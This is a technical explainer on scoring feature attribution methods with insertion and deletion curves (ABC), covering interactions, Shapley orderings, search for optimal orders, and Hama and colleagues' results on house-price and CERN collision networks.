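The scores add up to zero, and Hama and colleagues show that this holds for every additive model. In a random order, each feature's average place is (n + 1)/2, where its weight is zero, so the average ABC is also zero. A positive score means that the attribution did better than the average random order, and a negative score means that it did worse. A score near the negative of the best possible one usually points to reversed signs, because an attribution unrelated to the model would rarely put the features in reverse order.

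Letzgus and colleagues write that the straight line corresponds to random sorting. For additive models this is true on average, but the curve for a single random order can fall well above or below the line. Half of the orders in the table score 20 or more, so a score of 20 on this one pair is very weak evidence that an attribution is better than random sorting. Interactions can also move the average score of random orders away from zero, and then the line is no longer the right comparison.

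ABC can be zero even when the curve departs from the line. If three features with effects of +10, +30 and +10 are changed in that order, the predictions run 100, 110, 140, 150. The curve is below the line after one change and above it by the same amount after two, so ABC is 0, although a better order would have scored 20. Every attribution also scores zero on pairs where all features have the same effect, because the curve then follows the line in any order.

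Adding the same amount to every effect leaves ABC unchanged because the weights sum to zero. In an additive model, the score therefore measures how well an order separates high effects from low ones. Dividing the score by n gives the negative of the covariance between a feature's position in the order and its effect. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

### The units of the score

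AUC and ABC are sums of predictions, so they have the same units as f. For the two homes, ABC is 50,000 dollars and ABC/n is about 16,700 dollars. Hama and colleagues describe ABC/n as dollars explained per feature. It is also the average height of the insertion curve above the line, because it is an area divided by the width of the graph.

It is safer to read ABC/n as the curve's average height above the line. "Explained per feature" suggests that multiplying by n gives the difference in price, but three times 16,700 is about 50,000 and the homes differ by only 20,000. In the other version of the example, where the effects are +30, −10 and −20, the prices are equal and ABC/n is still about 16,700. The curve is that far above the line on average because the floor area raises the price before the other two changes bring it back down.

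Dividing ABC by n rescales the horizontal axis to run from 0 to 1, as in the RISE tests, but the vertical axis keeps its units, so a score in dollars and a score in cents are still not comparable.

Dividing by n also does not make models with different numbers of features comparable. Suppose the two homes also differ in the colour of the front door, which the model ignores. The best order now places the door between the lift and the station, the predictions are 100, 130, 140, 140, 120, and ABC rises from 50 to 80. ABC/n rises from 16.7 to 20 because the curve stays at its peak for an extra step, even though the attribution is no better at ranking the features that matter. With many irrelevant features, the best ABC/n would approach 30, half the combined size of the three real effects.

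## What interactions and random orders do to the score

When features interact, random orders no longer score zero on average as they do in the additive case, and sorting the features by their Shapley values no longer guarantees the highest score.

A change to the model of the two homes shows why. The larger floor area still adds 30 by itself, the lift adds 10 and the distance from the station subtracts 20. The model now adds another 15 when a home has both the larger floor area and the lift. Home x has neither, so its prediction stays at 100. The prediction for x' rises from 120 to 135.

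### Interaction terms

Hama and colleagues measure interactions by taking differences of differences. For a single feature j, the term Δⱼ is the change in the prediction when only that feature moves from its value in x to its value in x'. For two features,

Δ₁₂ = f(both changed) − f(only 1 changed) − f(only 2 changed) + f(x)

For floor area and lift, the interaction is 155 − 130 − 110 + 100 = 15. This is the difference between the 25 that the lift adds once the floor area has changed and the 10 it adds on its own.

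The same pattern of alternating signs works for a set u of any size:

Δ_u = Σ (−1)^(|u| − |v|) × f(x with the features in v changed), over all subsets v of u

Here |u| is the number of features in u, and the empty set gives Δ_∅ = f(x). The term for three features is the change in f when all three change, minus the terms for each single feature and each pair.

If w is the set of features changed so far, the prediction is the sum of the terms Δ_u over every u contained in w. Substituting the definition of Δ_u shows why. The prediction for a set v appears once for every u that contains v and is contained in w, with a plus sign if u has an even number of features beyond those in v and a minus sign if it has an odd number. When v is smaller than w, there are equally many of each sign, so they cancel. This leaves only the prediction for w itself, which appears once with a plus sign.

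Mathematicians call this an anchored decomposition, and Hama and colleagues trace it back at least to work by Sobol' in 1969. The better-known analysis of variance also splits a function into single effects and interactions, but it requires averaging over a distribution of inputs, while the anchored version uses only the two points and their hybrids. Its terms depend on which point is the anchor, although ABC does not. For example, starting from x' and moving the floor area back lowers the prediction by 45 instead of 30, because the bonus disappears too.

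### How an interaction enters the area

Number the features by their place in the order. After j changes, the prediction is the sum of Δ_u over all sets made up of the first j features. An interaction therefore contributes nothing until its last member has changed, and from then on it contributes in full. If the last member is in place L(u), the term appears in the predictions at steps L(u) to n, which makes n − L(u) + 1 of them. Adding up all the predictions gives

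AUC = Σ_u (n − L(u) + 1) × Δ_u

The empty set has L = 0, so f(x) is multiplied by n + 1. For the two homes, with the features taken in the order floor area, lift, station, the formula gives 4 × 100 + 3 × 30 + 2 × 10 − 20 + 2 × 15 = 520.

The straight line ends at f(x'), which is the sum of all the terms. Subtracting its area leaves

ABC = Σ ((n + 1)/2 − L(u)) × Δ_u, over all non-empty sets u

The deletion run takes the features in reverse, so an interaction appears when the member that came first in the insertion order finally changes. If that member's place in the insertion order is F(u), the deletion score is

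ABC' = Σ ((n + 1)/2 − F(u)) × Δ_u

| Features changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion curve | 100 | 130 | 155 | 135 | 520 |
| Straight line | 100 | 111.7 | 123.3 | 135 | 470 |
| Deletion curve | 100 | 80 | 90 | 135 | 405 |

ABC is 520 − 470 = 50, the same as without the bonus, and ABC' is 470 − 405 = 65. The bonus raises both the insertion curve at its second step and the end of the line. These two changes cancel when the interaction is completed in the middle of the order. In the deletion run, the bonus arrives only at the last step, so the curve lies further below the raised line.

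Subtracting one formula from the other gives

ABC' − ABC = Σ (L(u) − F(u)) × Δ_u

Each interaction is weighted by the distance between its first and last members. A deletion score above the insertion score therefore indicates that the interactions are positive on balance, and a deletion score below it indicates that they are negative. Equal scores do not prove that a model is additive, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

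These weights also change what counts as a good order. Hama and colleagues note that an order with a large AUC should put large single effects early, complete its positive interactions early, and leave at least one member of each negative interaction until very late.

### The average score of a random order

In a random order, the average place of a single feature is (n + 1)/2, the middle. The later of two features comes at 2(n + 1)/3 on average, and the last of k features at k(n + 1)/(k + 1), because k random places split the order into k + 1 gaps of equal average size. Putting this into the formula for ABC gives

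E(ABC) = (n + 1)/2 × Σ (1 − |u|)/(1 + |u|) × Δ_u

where E is the average over all orders. Single features drop out because 1 − |u| is zero. A pair has a weight of −1/3, a set of three −1/2, and larger sets approach −1. For the two homes the result is 2 × (−1/3) × 15 = −10.

Listing the six orders confirms this. In two of them, floor area and lift are the first two features, and the bonus leaves ABC unchanged. In the other four, one of them comes last, so the bonus arrives only at the end and lowers ABC by 15. The scores become 50, 30, 5, −35, −45 and −65, which average −10. Positive interactions put random curves below the line on average because the line spreads the bonus evenly over the whole run, while a random order usually adds it late.

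The average for deletion is +10. As with the image scores, random insertion and deletion runs have the same average area, so E(ABC) + E(ABC') = 0 for every model, with or without interactions.

On the two homes, an attribution that scores 0 does better than the average random order on the insertion test but worse on the deletion test. The correct order has a higher raw score on deletion (65) than on insertion (50), but it beats the average random order by more on insertion (60) than on deletion (55).

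Negative interactions have the opposite effect. Suppose a model adds 20 to a home's price for having somewhere to park, and x' has both a garage and a driveway while x has neither. Changing either feature first raises the prediction from 100 to 120, and then changing the other adds nothing. The interaction is −20, and both orders give predictions of 100, 120, 120. Every attribution scores +10 for insertion and −10 for deletion, however good or bad it is.

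Hama and colleagues found this pattern in a neural network trained on collision data from CERN, the particle physics laboratory. The network predicts the invariant mass of a pair of electrons, a quantity that physicists can calculate from the particles' energies and directions. As a check on the attribution methods, the researchers also scored random orders:

| Reference policy | ABC, random order | ABC', random order | Sum |
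|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of random observations | 3.795 | −3.797 | −0.002 |
| Average of the data as reference | 4.242 | −4.323 | −0.081 |

The individual scores are far from zero, but their sums are close to zero, as the theory predicts. The remaining −0.081 is about 2% of either score, which is small for a test that samples orders instead of averaging over all of them. The signs of the scores mean that the network's interactions are negative on balance. An attribution with an insertion score of 3 on the random pairs would look good compared with the straight line but be worse than a random order of the features.

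Anyone who reports ABC or ABC' alone therefore needs to score random orders on the same pairs of points and the same model.

### When the Shapley order is not the best

Interactions can also make the order given by Shapley values differ from the order that maximizes the area. Hama and colleagues show this with three features whose single effects are 3, 2 and 1, plus an interaction A between features 1 and 2. The Shapley value divides each interaction term equally among the features in it, so the values are 3 + A/2, 2 + A/2 and 1. As long as A is above −2, they rank the features 1, 2, 3.

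If we take f(x) as 0, the AUC for that order is 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 + 2A = 14 + 2A. The order 1, 3, 2 adds the interaction one step later and has an AUC of 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 2 + A = 13 + A. The second AUC is larger when A is below −1. So for any A between −2 and −1, sorting by Shapley value gives a worse insertion score than the same order with the last two features swapped.

With A = −1.5, the Shapley order 1, 2, 3 produces predictions of 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which sum to 11. The order 1, 3, 2 produces 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, which sum to 11.5. Feature 2 adds 2 if it changes before feature 1 but only 0.5 afterwards. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1.25, so it ranks ahead of feature 3. In the insertion run, however, feature 1 has already changed, so feature 2 adds only 0.5 and feature 3 adds 1.

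This cannot happen with two features, because only the middle prediction depends on the order, and the Shapley values rank the features by that same prediction. Hama and colleagues do not treat the mismatch as an error in either measure. A Shapley value combines a feature's effects in 2ⁿ⁻¹ situations, while one insertion run uses only one.

The Shapley order does better when the two tests are counted together. In the example, no ranking is best on both tests, but the Shapley ranking, 1, 2, 3, has the best total. Its deletion AUC of 8.5 is the lowest possible, so ABC + ABC' is 11 − 8.5 = 2.5. The ranking 1, 3, 2 has a deletion AUC of 9.5 and a sum of 2.

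That is no accident. In the sum of the two formulas, an interaction between features in places p and q has the weight n + 1 − p − q, which is the same as giving half the interaction to each feature and weighting each half by that feature's place. If a model has single effects and interactions between pairs but nothing larger, then

ABC + ABC' = 2 × Σⱼ ((n + 1)/2 − j) × φⱼ

where φⱼ is the Shapley value, for the change from x to x', of the feature in place j. Sorting by Shapley value maximizes this sum. For the two homes the values are 37.5, 17.5 and −20, and the formula gives 2 × (37.5 + 20) = 115, which is 50 + 65. The result can fail with interactions among three or more features, because the curves depend only on when the first and last members change and the Shapley value also gives a share to those in between.

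### Increasing functions of additive models

The Shapley order still maximizes the insertion AUC for an important class of models with interactions, which includes logistic regression. Logistic regression computes an additive score and converts it into a probability with an S-shaped function. Its curve creates interactions of every order, since the same feature moves the probability a lot near 50% and very little near 99%. But the function always increases, so a higher score means a higher probability.

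As in any additive model, sorting the features by their effects gives the highest possible score at every step, and therefore the highest probability. Shapley values give the same order because switching the feature with the larger effect produces the higher prediction whatever other features have already changed, and averaging over those cases preserves the ranking. Hama and colleagues prove the result by swapping neighbouring features in the order. They apply it to any strictly increasing function of an additive model, including the exponential, so it covers a model that adds up effects on the logarithm of a house price and reports the price in dollars.

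They also state that integrated gradients finds the best order for every differentiable increasing function of an additive model. Their proof covers the case where the additive part changes at a constant rate along the path, as in logistic regression. The claim can fail if the additive part has curved terms. One example is f = (x₁ + 0.9x₂³)², with both inputs moving from 0 to 1. Changing x₁ first raises f to 1, while changing x₂ first raises it to only 0.81, so x₁ should come first. Integrated gradients puts x₂ first, assigning it 2.16 and x₁ 1.45, because 0.9x₂³ grows mostly late in the path, where the square is steepest.

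ABC scores differ between the additive and probability scales even where the best order is the same. The chance level is zero on the additive scale, but on the probability scale it depends on the interactions. Two imperfect attributions can also rank in a different order on the two scales if their curves cross.

### Finding the best order exactly

With n features there are n! possible orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 features. Finding the best one does not require checking them all, because a prediction depends only on which features have changed and not on the order in which they did. Write v(S) for the prediction after changing the features in S, and B(S) for the largest sum of predictions along any route from x to that hybrid. The last feature to change on the route must be one of the members of S, so

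B(S) = v(S) + the largest B(S without i), over all features i in S

Starting from B(∅) = f(x) and working up through larger sets gives the maximum AUC for all n features. Recording which feature came last at each stage gives the order. For the three-feature example with A = −1.5, the calculation is:

| Features changed | Prediction | Best sum | Last feature on best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – |
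| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 4.5 | 11.5 | 2 |

Reading the last column backwards from the bottom row gives 2, 3, 1, so the best order is 1, 3, 2. This technique, called dynamic programming, needs 2ⁿ predictions and n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons. For 20 features, that is about a million predictions and ten million comparisons. For the deletion test, the tester chooses the smallest sum at each stage instead. For the combined score, the tester replaces v(S) with v(S) minus the prediction after changing all the other features.

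Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the same 2ⁿ predictions as finding the best possible score, so anyone who has done the calculation can find that score without running the model again. Knowing the maximum makes individual results easier to interpret. On the two homes with the bonus, the chance score is −10 and the maximum is 50, so an attribution that scores 30 is two-thirds of the way from chance to the maximum.

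For larger n, the computation is impractical. *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* (Wang and Wang, 2024) argues that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Its proof translates the travelling salesman problem into this one, but the translation lets the model's output depend on which feature comes next in the order. A real model gives the same output for the same hybrid, regardless of the order that produced it, so the proof is invalid as written. The problem is still hard when a tester can only query the model. If exactly one set of half the features produced a high output, finding it could require trying nearly every such set.

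### Searching for high scores

A faster alternative is to choose, at each step, the feature that gives the best next prediction. This greedy search finds the best order for additive models but can miss interactions. Suppose features 1 and 2 add 10 to the prediction when both are present but nothing alone, while feature 3 adds 1. Greedy insertion starts with feature 3 and produces predictions of 0, 1, 1 and 11, which sum to 13. Inserting features 1 and 2 first produces 0, 0, 10 and 11, which sum to 21.

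Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, used beam search, which extends many partial orders at once and keeps the best 100 at each step. They applied it to a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, with words as the features. They tried to maximize the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC, averaged over steps. The search reached 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME and 0.578 for SHAP, and took slightly less time than LIME. Random orders scored 0.006, close to the zero expected for this difference.

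Wang and Wang's method, TRACE, searches over complete feature orders. It starts with a random order, repeatedly swaps two features and keeps the swap if the score improves. It also keeps some swaps that lower the score, less often as the search goes on, to avoid getting stuck too early. The features were square patches of photographs, usually 49 per image, and the search again maximized the difference between the two areas. Across six image classifiers and three kinds of reference image, TRACE scored between 1.7 and 2.7 times as high as the best of eight existing attribution methods. For the network ResNet-18 with one of these reference images, the totals were 31.69 for TRACE and 16.24 for the runner-up, Grad-CAM.

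To check how close TRACE came to the optimum, Wang and Wang divided images into only 16 patches and found the best set of each size separately. These sets need not be nested, so together they give a limit that no order can beat, and TRACE almost reached it. Since this check required the output for all 65,536 sets, they could have used dynamic programming to find the exact optimum from the same outputs.

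The choice of output also mattered. An order that TRACE optimized for ResNet-18's raw class score got 24.98 when Wang and Wang graded it on probability, about a fifth less than the order optimized for probability got. The guarantee for increasing functions does not apply here, because the probability of one class also depends on the scores of all the others.

Two methods from 2026 train a separate network to produce high-scoring attributions, which avoids a new search for every image. One is Ra-NEM, from *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. During training, it picks a random number k, keeps the k pixels that the network ranks highest, and rewards the network when the classifier's output stays close to the original. The average of this reward over k is the insertion area. The paper describes optimizing these curves directly as new, although Zhou and Shah had done it by search four years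 earlier.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a network on both areas. Sorting makes this difficult because a small change in an attribution usually leaves the order unchanged, which gives the network nothing to learn from. They replace the sorted order with a table of fractional places, in which a pixel can be partly third and partly fourth. They also train on regions of varying size, partly to reduce single-pixel shortcuts. A network rewarded only for the area can raise it with pixel patterns that disturb the classifier without showing what it normally relies on.

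*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2024) trains the predictor itself so that its explanations get better insertion and deletion scores while it stays accurate. A rise in the score after this training doesn't show whether the attribution method has improved.

### Whether the highest-scoring order is the best explanation

Zhou and Shah argue for optimization by asking why researchers who accept the score as a measure of an explanation's quality would use any explanation other than the one that maximizes it. Wang and Wang likewise recommend TRACE as an explanation in its own right, because it has a clear meaning as the order of deletion that affects the output most. But they also warn that every metric has some explanation that maximizes it, and ask whether that is the explanation people want.

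Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that the optimized sequences maximize the change in the prediction but depart from the purpose of an explanation, which is to reflect how the model behaves.

Zhou and Shah tested for this kind of overfitting. Their searched rankings also did well on related measures they had not optimized. Removing 25.2% of the words in the searched order was enough to change the classifier's decision, compared with 28.1% for LIME. Adding random noise to the rankings did not make their scores fall sharply. Both results are evidence against the search having merely found freak word combinations, but the measures still rely on deleting words and observing how the same classifier responds.

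Planted evidence gives a more independent test. Zhou and Shah assigned labels at random, so that the original reviews carried no information about them, and then altered the text to give the label away. In some data sets they added a telltale sentence, either to reviews with both labels or to those with only one. In others they replaced common words, for example changing "a" to "the". They trained new models on these data and recorded what share of the planted words each method ranked at the top:

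| Ranking | Score on the original model | Sentence added, both labels | Sentence added, one label | Words replaced, both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Plain gradient | 0.218 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Beam search was clearly the best at finding the planted words when only one label had a telltale sentence. Zhou and Shah explain that this case closely matches what the score measures, because deleting the sentence turns the review into a typical example of the other label. When both labels had their own sentences, deletion could not have this effect. LIME then found more of the planted words than beam search, and so did the plain gradient, which had by far the lowest score of the four methods on the original model. A much higher area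 score therefore did not reliably mean that a method was better at finding the evidence a model used.

ABC also depends only on the order of the attributions, not on their size. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (2024) makes the same point about the image tests. For the two homes, attributions of 37.5, 17.5 and −20 get the same score as 3, 2 and 1, although only the first set adds up to the difference in price. Searching for the best order therefore ranks the features but doesn't show how much each one contributes.

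All of these experiments used classifiers. The same searches would work on a regression model, since the AUC is a sum of predictions. However, the risk of favoring an order because of one implausible input is greater, because a price, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. If a model valued an implausible combination of two homes' features at ten times the price of either home, the order with the highest ABC would very probably include that combination, and that single prediction could make up most of the score.

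## Results on house prices and particle collisions

Hama and colleagues used ABC to compare six attribution methods on two data sets: house prices in Bangalore and the CERN electron collisions from the previous section. They trained one neural network on each. Kernel SHAP had the best scores overall, and integrated gradients scored nearly as well with a small fraction of the computation.

### Choosing pairs of houses

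*Housing Prices In Metropolitan Areas Of India*, posted by ruchi798 on the data-sharing website Kaggle, lists scraped house prices and the amenities of each house. A value of 9 means there was no information about an amenity. Most of the 6,207 Bangalore records lacked nearly every feature, so Hama and colleagues kept only the 1,591 complete ones. Of the 38 features they used, floor area and number of bedrooms are numerical. The other 36 are binary, and most record whether the house has a particular amenity.

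The network was trained on a random 80% of the houses, and ABC was computed for 391 held-out houses. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 20% of the 1,591 houses is about 318.

Each held-out house x had a reference point x', which was another held-out house. The candidates were the 20 houses closest to x among those that differed from it in at least 12 features. The reference point was the candidate whose predicted price differed most from that of x.

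Requiring many different features makes the ranking harder to get right. Keeping the two houses close makes the hybrids less unrealistic, and requiring a large difference in predicted price selects the pairs that most need explaining.

### Choosing pairs of collisions

The second data set comes from *Events with two electrons from 2010* (McCauley, 2014), a release of 100,000 collision events for teaching and outreach, with a warning that the data are not suitable for a full physics analysis. The network predicts the invariant mass of the two electrons, which lies between 2 and 110 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass. The network has 16 inputs, eight for each electron: the total energy, the momentum in three directions, the momentum across the beam, two angles and the charge.

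Hama and colleagues trained this network on 79,931 events and scored the methods on 2,000 others. The pairing rule was the same except that all 16 features, including both charges, had to differ. They call this version the counterfactual policy.

Physics gives a partial ground truth here. A standard formula recovers the mass from the energies and momenta alone, with an average error of 0.6%, so a good network should ignore the charges. An attribution could help to check that it does. The researchers ran such checks but left the results out of the article. The checks would have tested the network as much as the attribution methods, because a correct attribution must give the charges some weight if the network uses them.

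### The scores

The table gives the average ABC for insertion and ABC' for deletion, with standard errors in brackets. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Bangalore, insertion | Bangalore, deletion | CERN, insertion | CERN, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 (0.034) | 0.423 (0.032) | 18.535 (0.215) | 16.752 (0.176) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.572 (0.033) | 0.422 (0.032) | 18.289 (0.213) | 16.315 (0.173) |
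| DeepLIFT | 0.548 (0.032) | 0.425 (0.031) | 18.118 (0.211) | 16.646 (0.176) |
| LIME | 0.499 (0.028) | 0.395 (0.032) | 17.319 (0.209) | 15.845 (0.170) |
| Input times gradient | 0.206 (0.027) | 0.185 (0.029) | 7.620 (0.216) | 7.940 (0.187) |
| Plain gradient | −0.093 (0.026) | −0.098 (0.029) | −1.310 (0.252) | 0.226 (0.256) |
| Random order | −0.020 (0.023) | −0.023 (0.012) | −0.380 (0.175) | −0.268 (0.179) |

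The Bangalore network predicts prices in units of 10 million rupees, so a score of 0.628 is 6.28 million rupees. Dividing this by the 38 features gives the average height of the insertion curve above the straight line, about 165,000 rupees. For CERN, dividing 18.535 GeV by 16 features gives an average height of about 1.2 GeV.

The average height for the houses depends partly on how many feature values the two houses share. Copying a value from x' into x changes nothing if both houses have the same value, so in a pair that differs in 12 of the 38 features, 26 steps are flat. A good attribution places those 26 features in the middle of the order, which raises the score without improving the ranking, as with the front door in the earlier example.

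Random orders scored close to zero in all four columns, so the straight line is a reasonable standard of comparison for these pairs. The random insertion and deletion scores should cancel on average, so both being slightly negative is most likely sampling noise.

The differences between the top methods are small but mostly real. On Bangalore insertion, Kernel SHAP beat integrated gradients by 0.057, with a standard error of 0.007. This error is much smaller than those in the table because both methods ran on the same pairs, so the large variation from pair to pair cancels out. On CERN, the lead was 0.246 for insertion and 0.437 for deletion, each with a standard error of 0.025. On Bangalore deletion, the difference was 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero, and DeepLIFT scored slightly higher than both.

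The scores vary widely around their averages. A standard error of 0.034 over 391 pairs implies a standard deviation of about 0.67, larger than the average score of 0.628. Hama and colleagues found that the Kernel SHAP scores had a long tail, so a minority of pairs contribute much of the average. They also found pairs on which Kernel SHAP did much better than integrated gradients in one test and about equally well in the other.

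On the CERN data, the correlation between a pair's insertion and deletion scores was 0.82 for Kernel SHAP and 0.80 for integrated gradients. It would be exactly 1 in an additive model, so interactions affect the scores but do not dominate them.

The methods that did well scored higher on insertion than on deletion, especially for the houses, possibly because features multiply a price instead of adding to it. Suppose x and x' both have a predicted price of 100, but x' has a better floor plan, which raises the price by half, and a worse location, which lowers it by a third. The insertion curve is 100, 150, 100 and the deletion curve is 100, 66.7, 100. ABC is 50 and ABC' is only 33.3, although both runs use the correct order.

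### Kernel SHAP's lead and its cost

Kernel SHAP leads partly because of how the score is defined, since ordering features by Shapley value gives the best total of ABC and ABC' in any model without interactions among three or more features. The networks probably have such interactions, but poor scores for Shapley values would still be surprising. The size of the gap between Kernel SHAP and the methods that need less computation is therefore more informative than the fact that Kernel SHAP leads.

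The CERN data has only 16 features, so Hama and colleagues could compute exact Shapley values by running the network on all 65,536 hybrids of each pair. As the previous section explained, the same outputs are enough to find the best possible score for each pair, but the published tables do not include it. It is therefore unclear how much 18.535 could be improved.

The houses have 2³⁸ possible combinations of features, about 275 billion, so the researchers ran Kernel SHAP with 120,000 samples per pair. This was probably more than necessary for many pairs. Two houses that differ in 12 features have only 4,096 distinct hybrids. For any pair that differs in up to 16 features, an exact calculation takes fewer than 120,000 predictions.

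Integrated gradients used 500 points along the path from x' to x. Kernel SHAP ran the model 240 times as often for the houses and 131 times as often for the collisions, although computing a gradient takes somewhat longer than making a prediction.

DeepLIFT takes even less computation. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain that it approximates integrated gradients in a single step, replacing the gradient at each nonlinear unit with its average over the change from the reference to the target. On CERN, DeepLIFT's total over the two tests was slightly higher than that of integrated gradients. Both networks here were plain feedforward ones, and this result may not carry over to other kinds. Ancona and colleagues found that the approximation breaks down in recurrent networks that multiply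 signals together, such as LSTMs. Hama and colleagues prefer integrated gradients as the fast method because it works on a wider range of models.

LIME had far fewer predictions to work with than Kernel SHAP, which had 120,000. The researchers ran LIME with the default settings of Captum, a software library of attribution methods. Captum's documentation page *Lime* gives the default number of samples as 25 in one place and 50 in another, and other releases may differ. If the experiments used a number in that range, LIME had to estimate 38 coefficients from a few dozen predictions. In that case, its score of 0.499 against Kernel SHAP's 0.628 is quite good, and more samples might have closed some of the gap.

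### Binary features in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients needs the model's slope at every point between x' and x. For a binary feature, such as whether a house has a swimming pool, these points include values like 0.4 that no real house has. The network accepts such values as input, but nothing in the training data determines what it should output for them.

Hama and colleagues considered three solutions. The first, casting, treats the binary values as ordinary numbers and uses whatever the network returns. The second replaces the network with an interpolation between its predictions at the real values. With one binary feature, the interpolated output at 0.4 is 0.6 times the prediction without the pool plus 0.4 times the prediction with it. With m binary features, the interpolation requires 2ᵐ predictions, or about 69 billion for the 36 in the Bangalore data. In the third, the path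 jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, such as halfway. If all the features jump at the same point, someone has to choose the order of the jumps, and averaging over all the orders again takes too much computation.

They chose casting because it is the simplest option, but it can give different attributions to two models that agree on every valid input. For example, x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ are equal whenever both inputs are 0 or 1. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients assigns ½ to each input of the first function, but ⅔ and ⅓ to the inputs of the second. Shapley values are ½ and ½ for both functions because they use only inputs of 0 and 1.

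Casting seems to have done little harm. Integrated gradients scored 9% below Kernel SHAP on Bangalore insertion and about 1% below it on CERN insertion, where two of the 16 features are binary. This is consistent with casting slightly lowering the scores of integrated gradients, but the two methods tied on Bangalore deletion, which used the same attributions as Bangalore insertion.

### Methods that ignore the reference point

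The large gap in the table is between the top four methods and the two simple gradient methods, plain gradient and input times gradient. The top four all use x' in their calculations, while the simple gradient methods use only x. Hama and colleagues say it is not surprising that the simple gradient methods score lower on a test defined by both x and x'.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of capital after ten years, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradient measures the effect of a small change and is larger for the second investment, which is the right answer for someone deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 dollars and the second 10,000, so ranking the investments by the effect of the whole amount reverses the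 order.

The plain gradient is also at a disadvantage on ABC because it does not account for whether a feature increases or decreases from x to x'. A positive slope for floor area means that more space raises the price. If x' has less floor area than x, moving to x' lowers the price, but the gradient still places floor area among the features that raise it. If the signs are right about as often as they are wrong, we should expect a score near zero. The plain gradient's scores therefore do not mean that it measures the network's slopes badly.

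Input times gradient implicitly uses zero as its reference. The researchers standardized the numerical inputs, so zero is their average. The average is a poor substitute for a nearby house or collision. But when the researchers used the average of the CERN data as x', the method matched integrated gradients on insertion.

A fairer test of gradients would multiply each slope by x'ᵢ − xᵢ. This method needs one gradient instead of 500 and gives every feature a direction. The comparison did not include it, so the results do not show how much of integrated gradients' success comes from following the whole path.

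### How far the ranking applies

The choice of pairs also limits the conclusions. For each x, the pairing rule selects the neighbor with the most different prediction. This favors places where the network's output changes sharply, so the average scores don't describe typical houses or collisions. A large difference in prediction does not automatically raise ABC, since a pair whose features all have the same effect scores zero however far apart the predictions are. But other pairs could change the size of the scores, and possibly the order of closely matched methods.

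Each data set also has only one network, so the standard errors cover variation between pairs but not variation from retraining the network or using a different kind of model. The CERN network is very accurate overall but consistently underestimates the highest masses.

Later work has not filled this gap. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022), from the same group, reuses the CERN data. Letzgus and colleagues computed ABC on several other regression benchmarks, but they did so to compare XpertAI with ordinary uses of integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, not to check Kernel SHAP's lead.

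### Removing features and retraining

All of these scores come from running a trained network on hybrids, some of which may be unlike anything in its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), a test for image classifiers that avoids this problem. The tester replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with an average colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A good attribution should make the accuracy fall faster than a random ranking does.

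When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar look, not from lost information. Under ROAR, the basic methods they tested, including integrated gradients, were no better than a random ranking.

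Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests for this reason, but every point on its curve requires training a network from scratch. Hama and colleagues therefore applied it only to Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. They replaced features in steps, from 10% of them to all of them, using the training average for numerical features and the most common value for discrete ones. After each step they retrained the network and measured its Huber loss on held-out data, which squares small errors and counts large ones in proportion to their size. They repeated the procedure five times.

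As features were removed, the loss for both methods on both data sets rose in an almost straight line from its value with all features to its value with none. Removing the features ranked most important therefore raised the loss about as much as removing those ranked least important. If an attribution finds the features that matter for accuracy, the loss should rise steeply at first and then level off.

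Hama and colleagues offer two explanations. Both methods may fail to identify the features that matter for accuracy, or most features may be replaceable by combinations of others, so that a retrained network can make up for their removal. The second is very plausible for the CERN data, where only eight of the 16 features are independent. For example, the momentum across the beam can be calculated from two of the directional momenta. *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025) gives a clear example from simulated data with many correlated features. Its first three models had the same accuracy score, 0.7899, although each new model left out the previous model's most important feature.

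Redundancy alone should not produce a straight line, though. If a feature has a perfect substitute, the loss stays flat until both are removed and then jumps, as Hooker and colleagues point out in the case of accuracy. The curve would then fall below the line. A straight curve could result from a good ranking bending it upwards while redundancy bends it downwards.

A random ranking would help separate the two effects, because the straight line is not the chance level in ROAR. On ImageNet, a straight fall in accuracy would leave only about 8% after 90% of the pixels were removed, but random removal left 63.53%. If random removal also did little damage to the house-price network, the straight curves would be a success for both methods. Hama and colleagues used a different control, removing features in order of signed attribution, highest first, instead of by absolute size.

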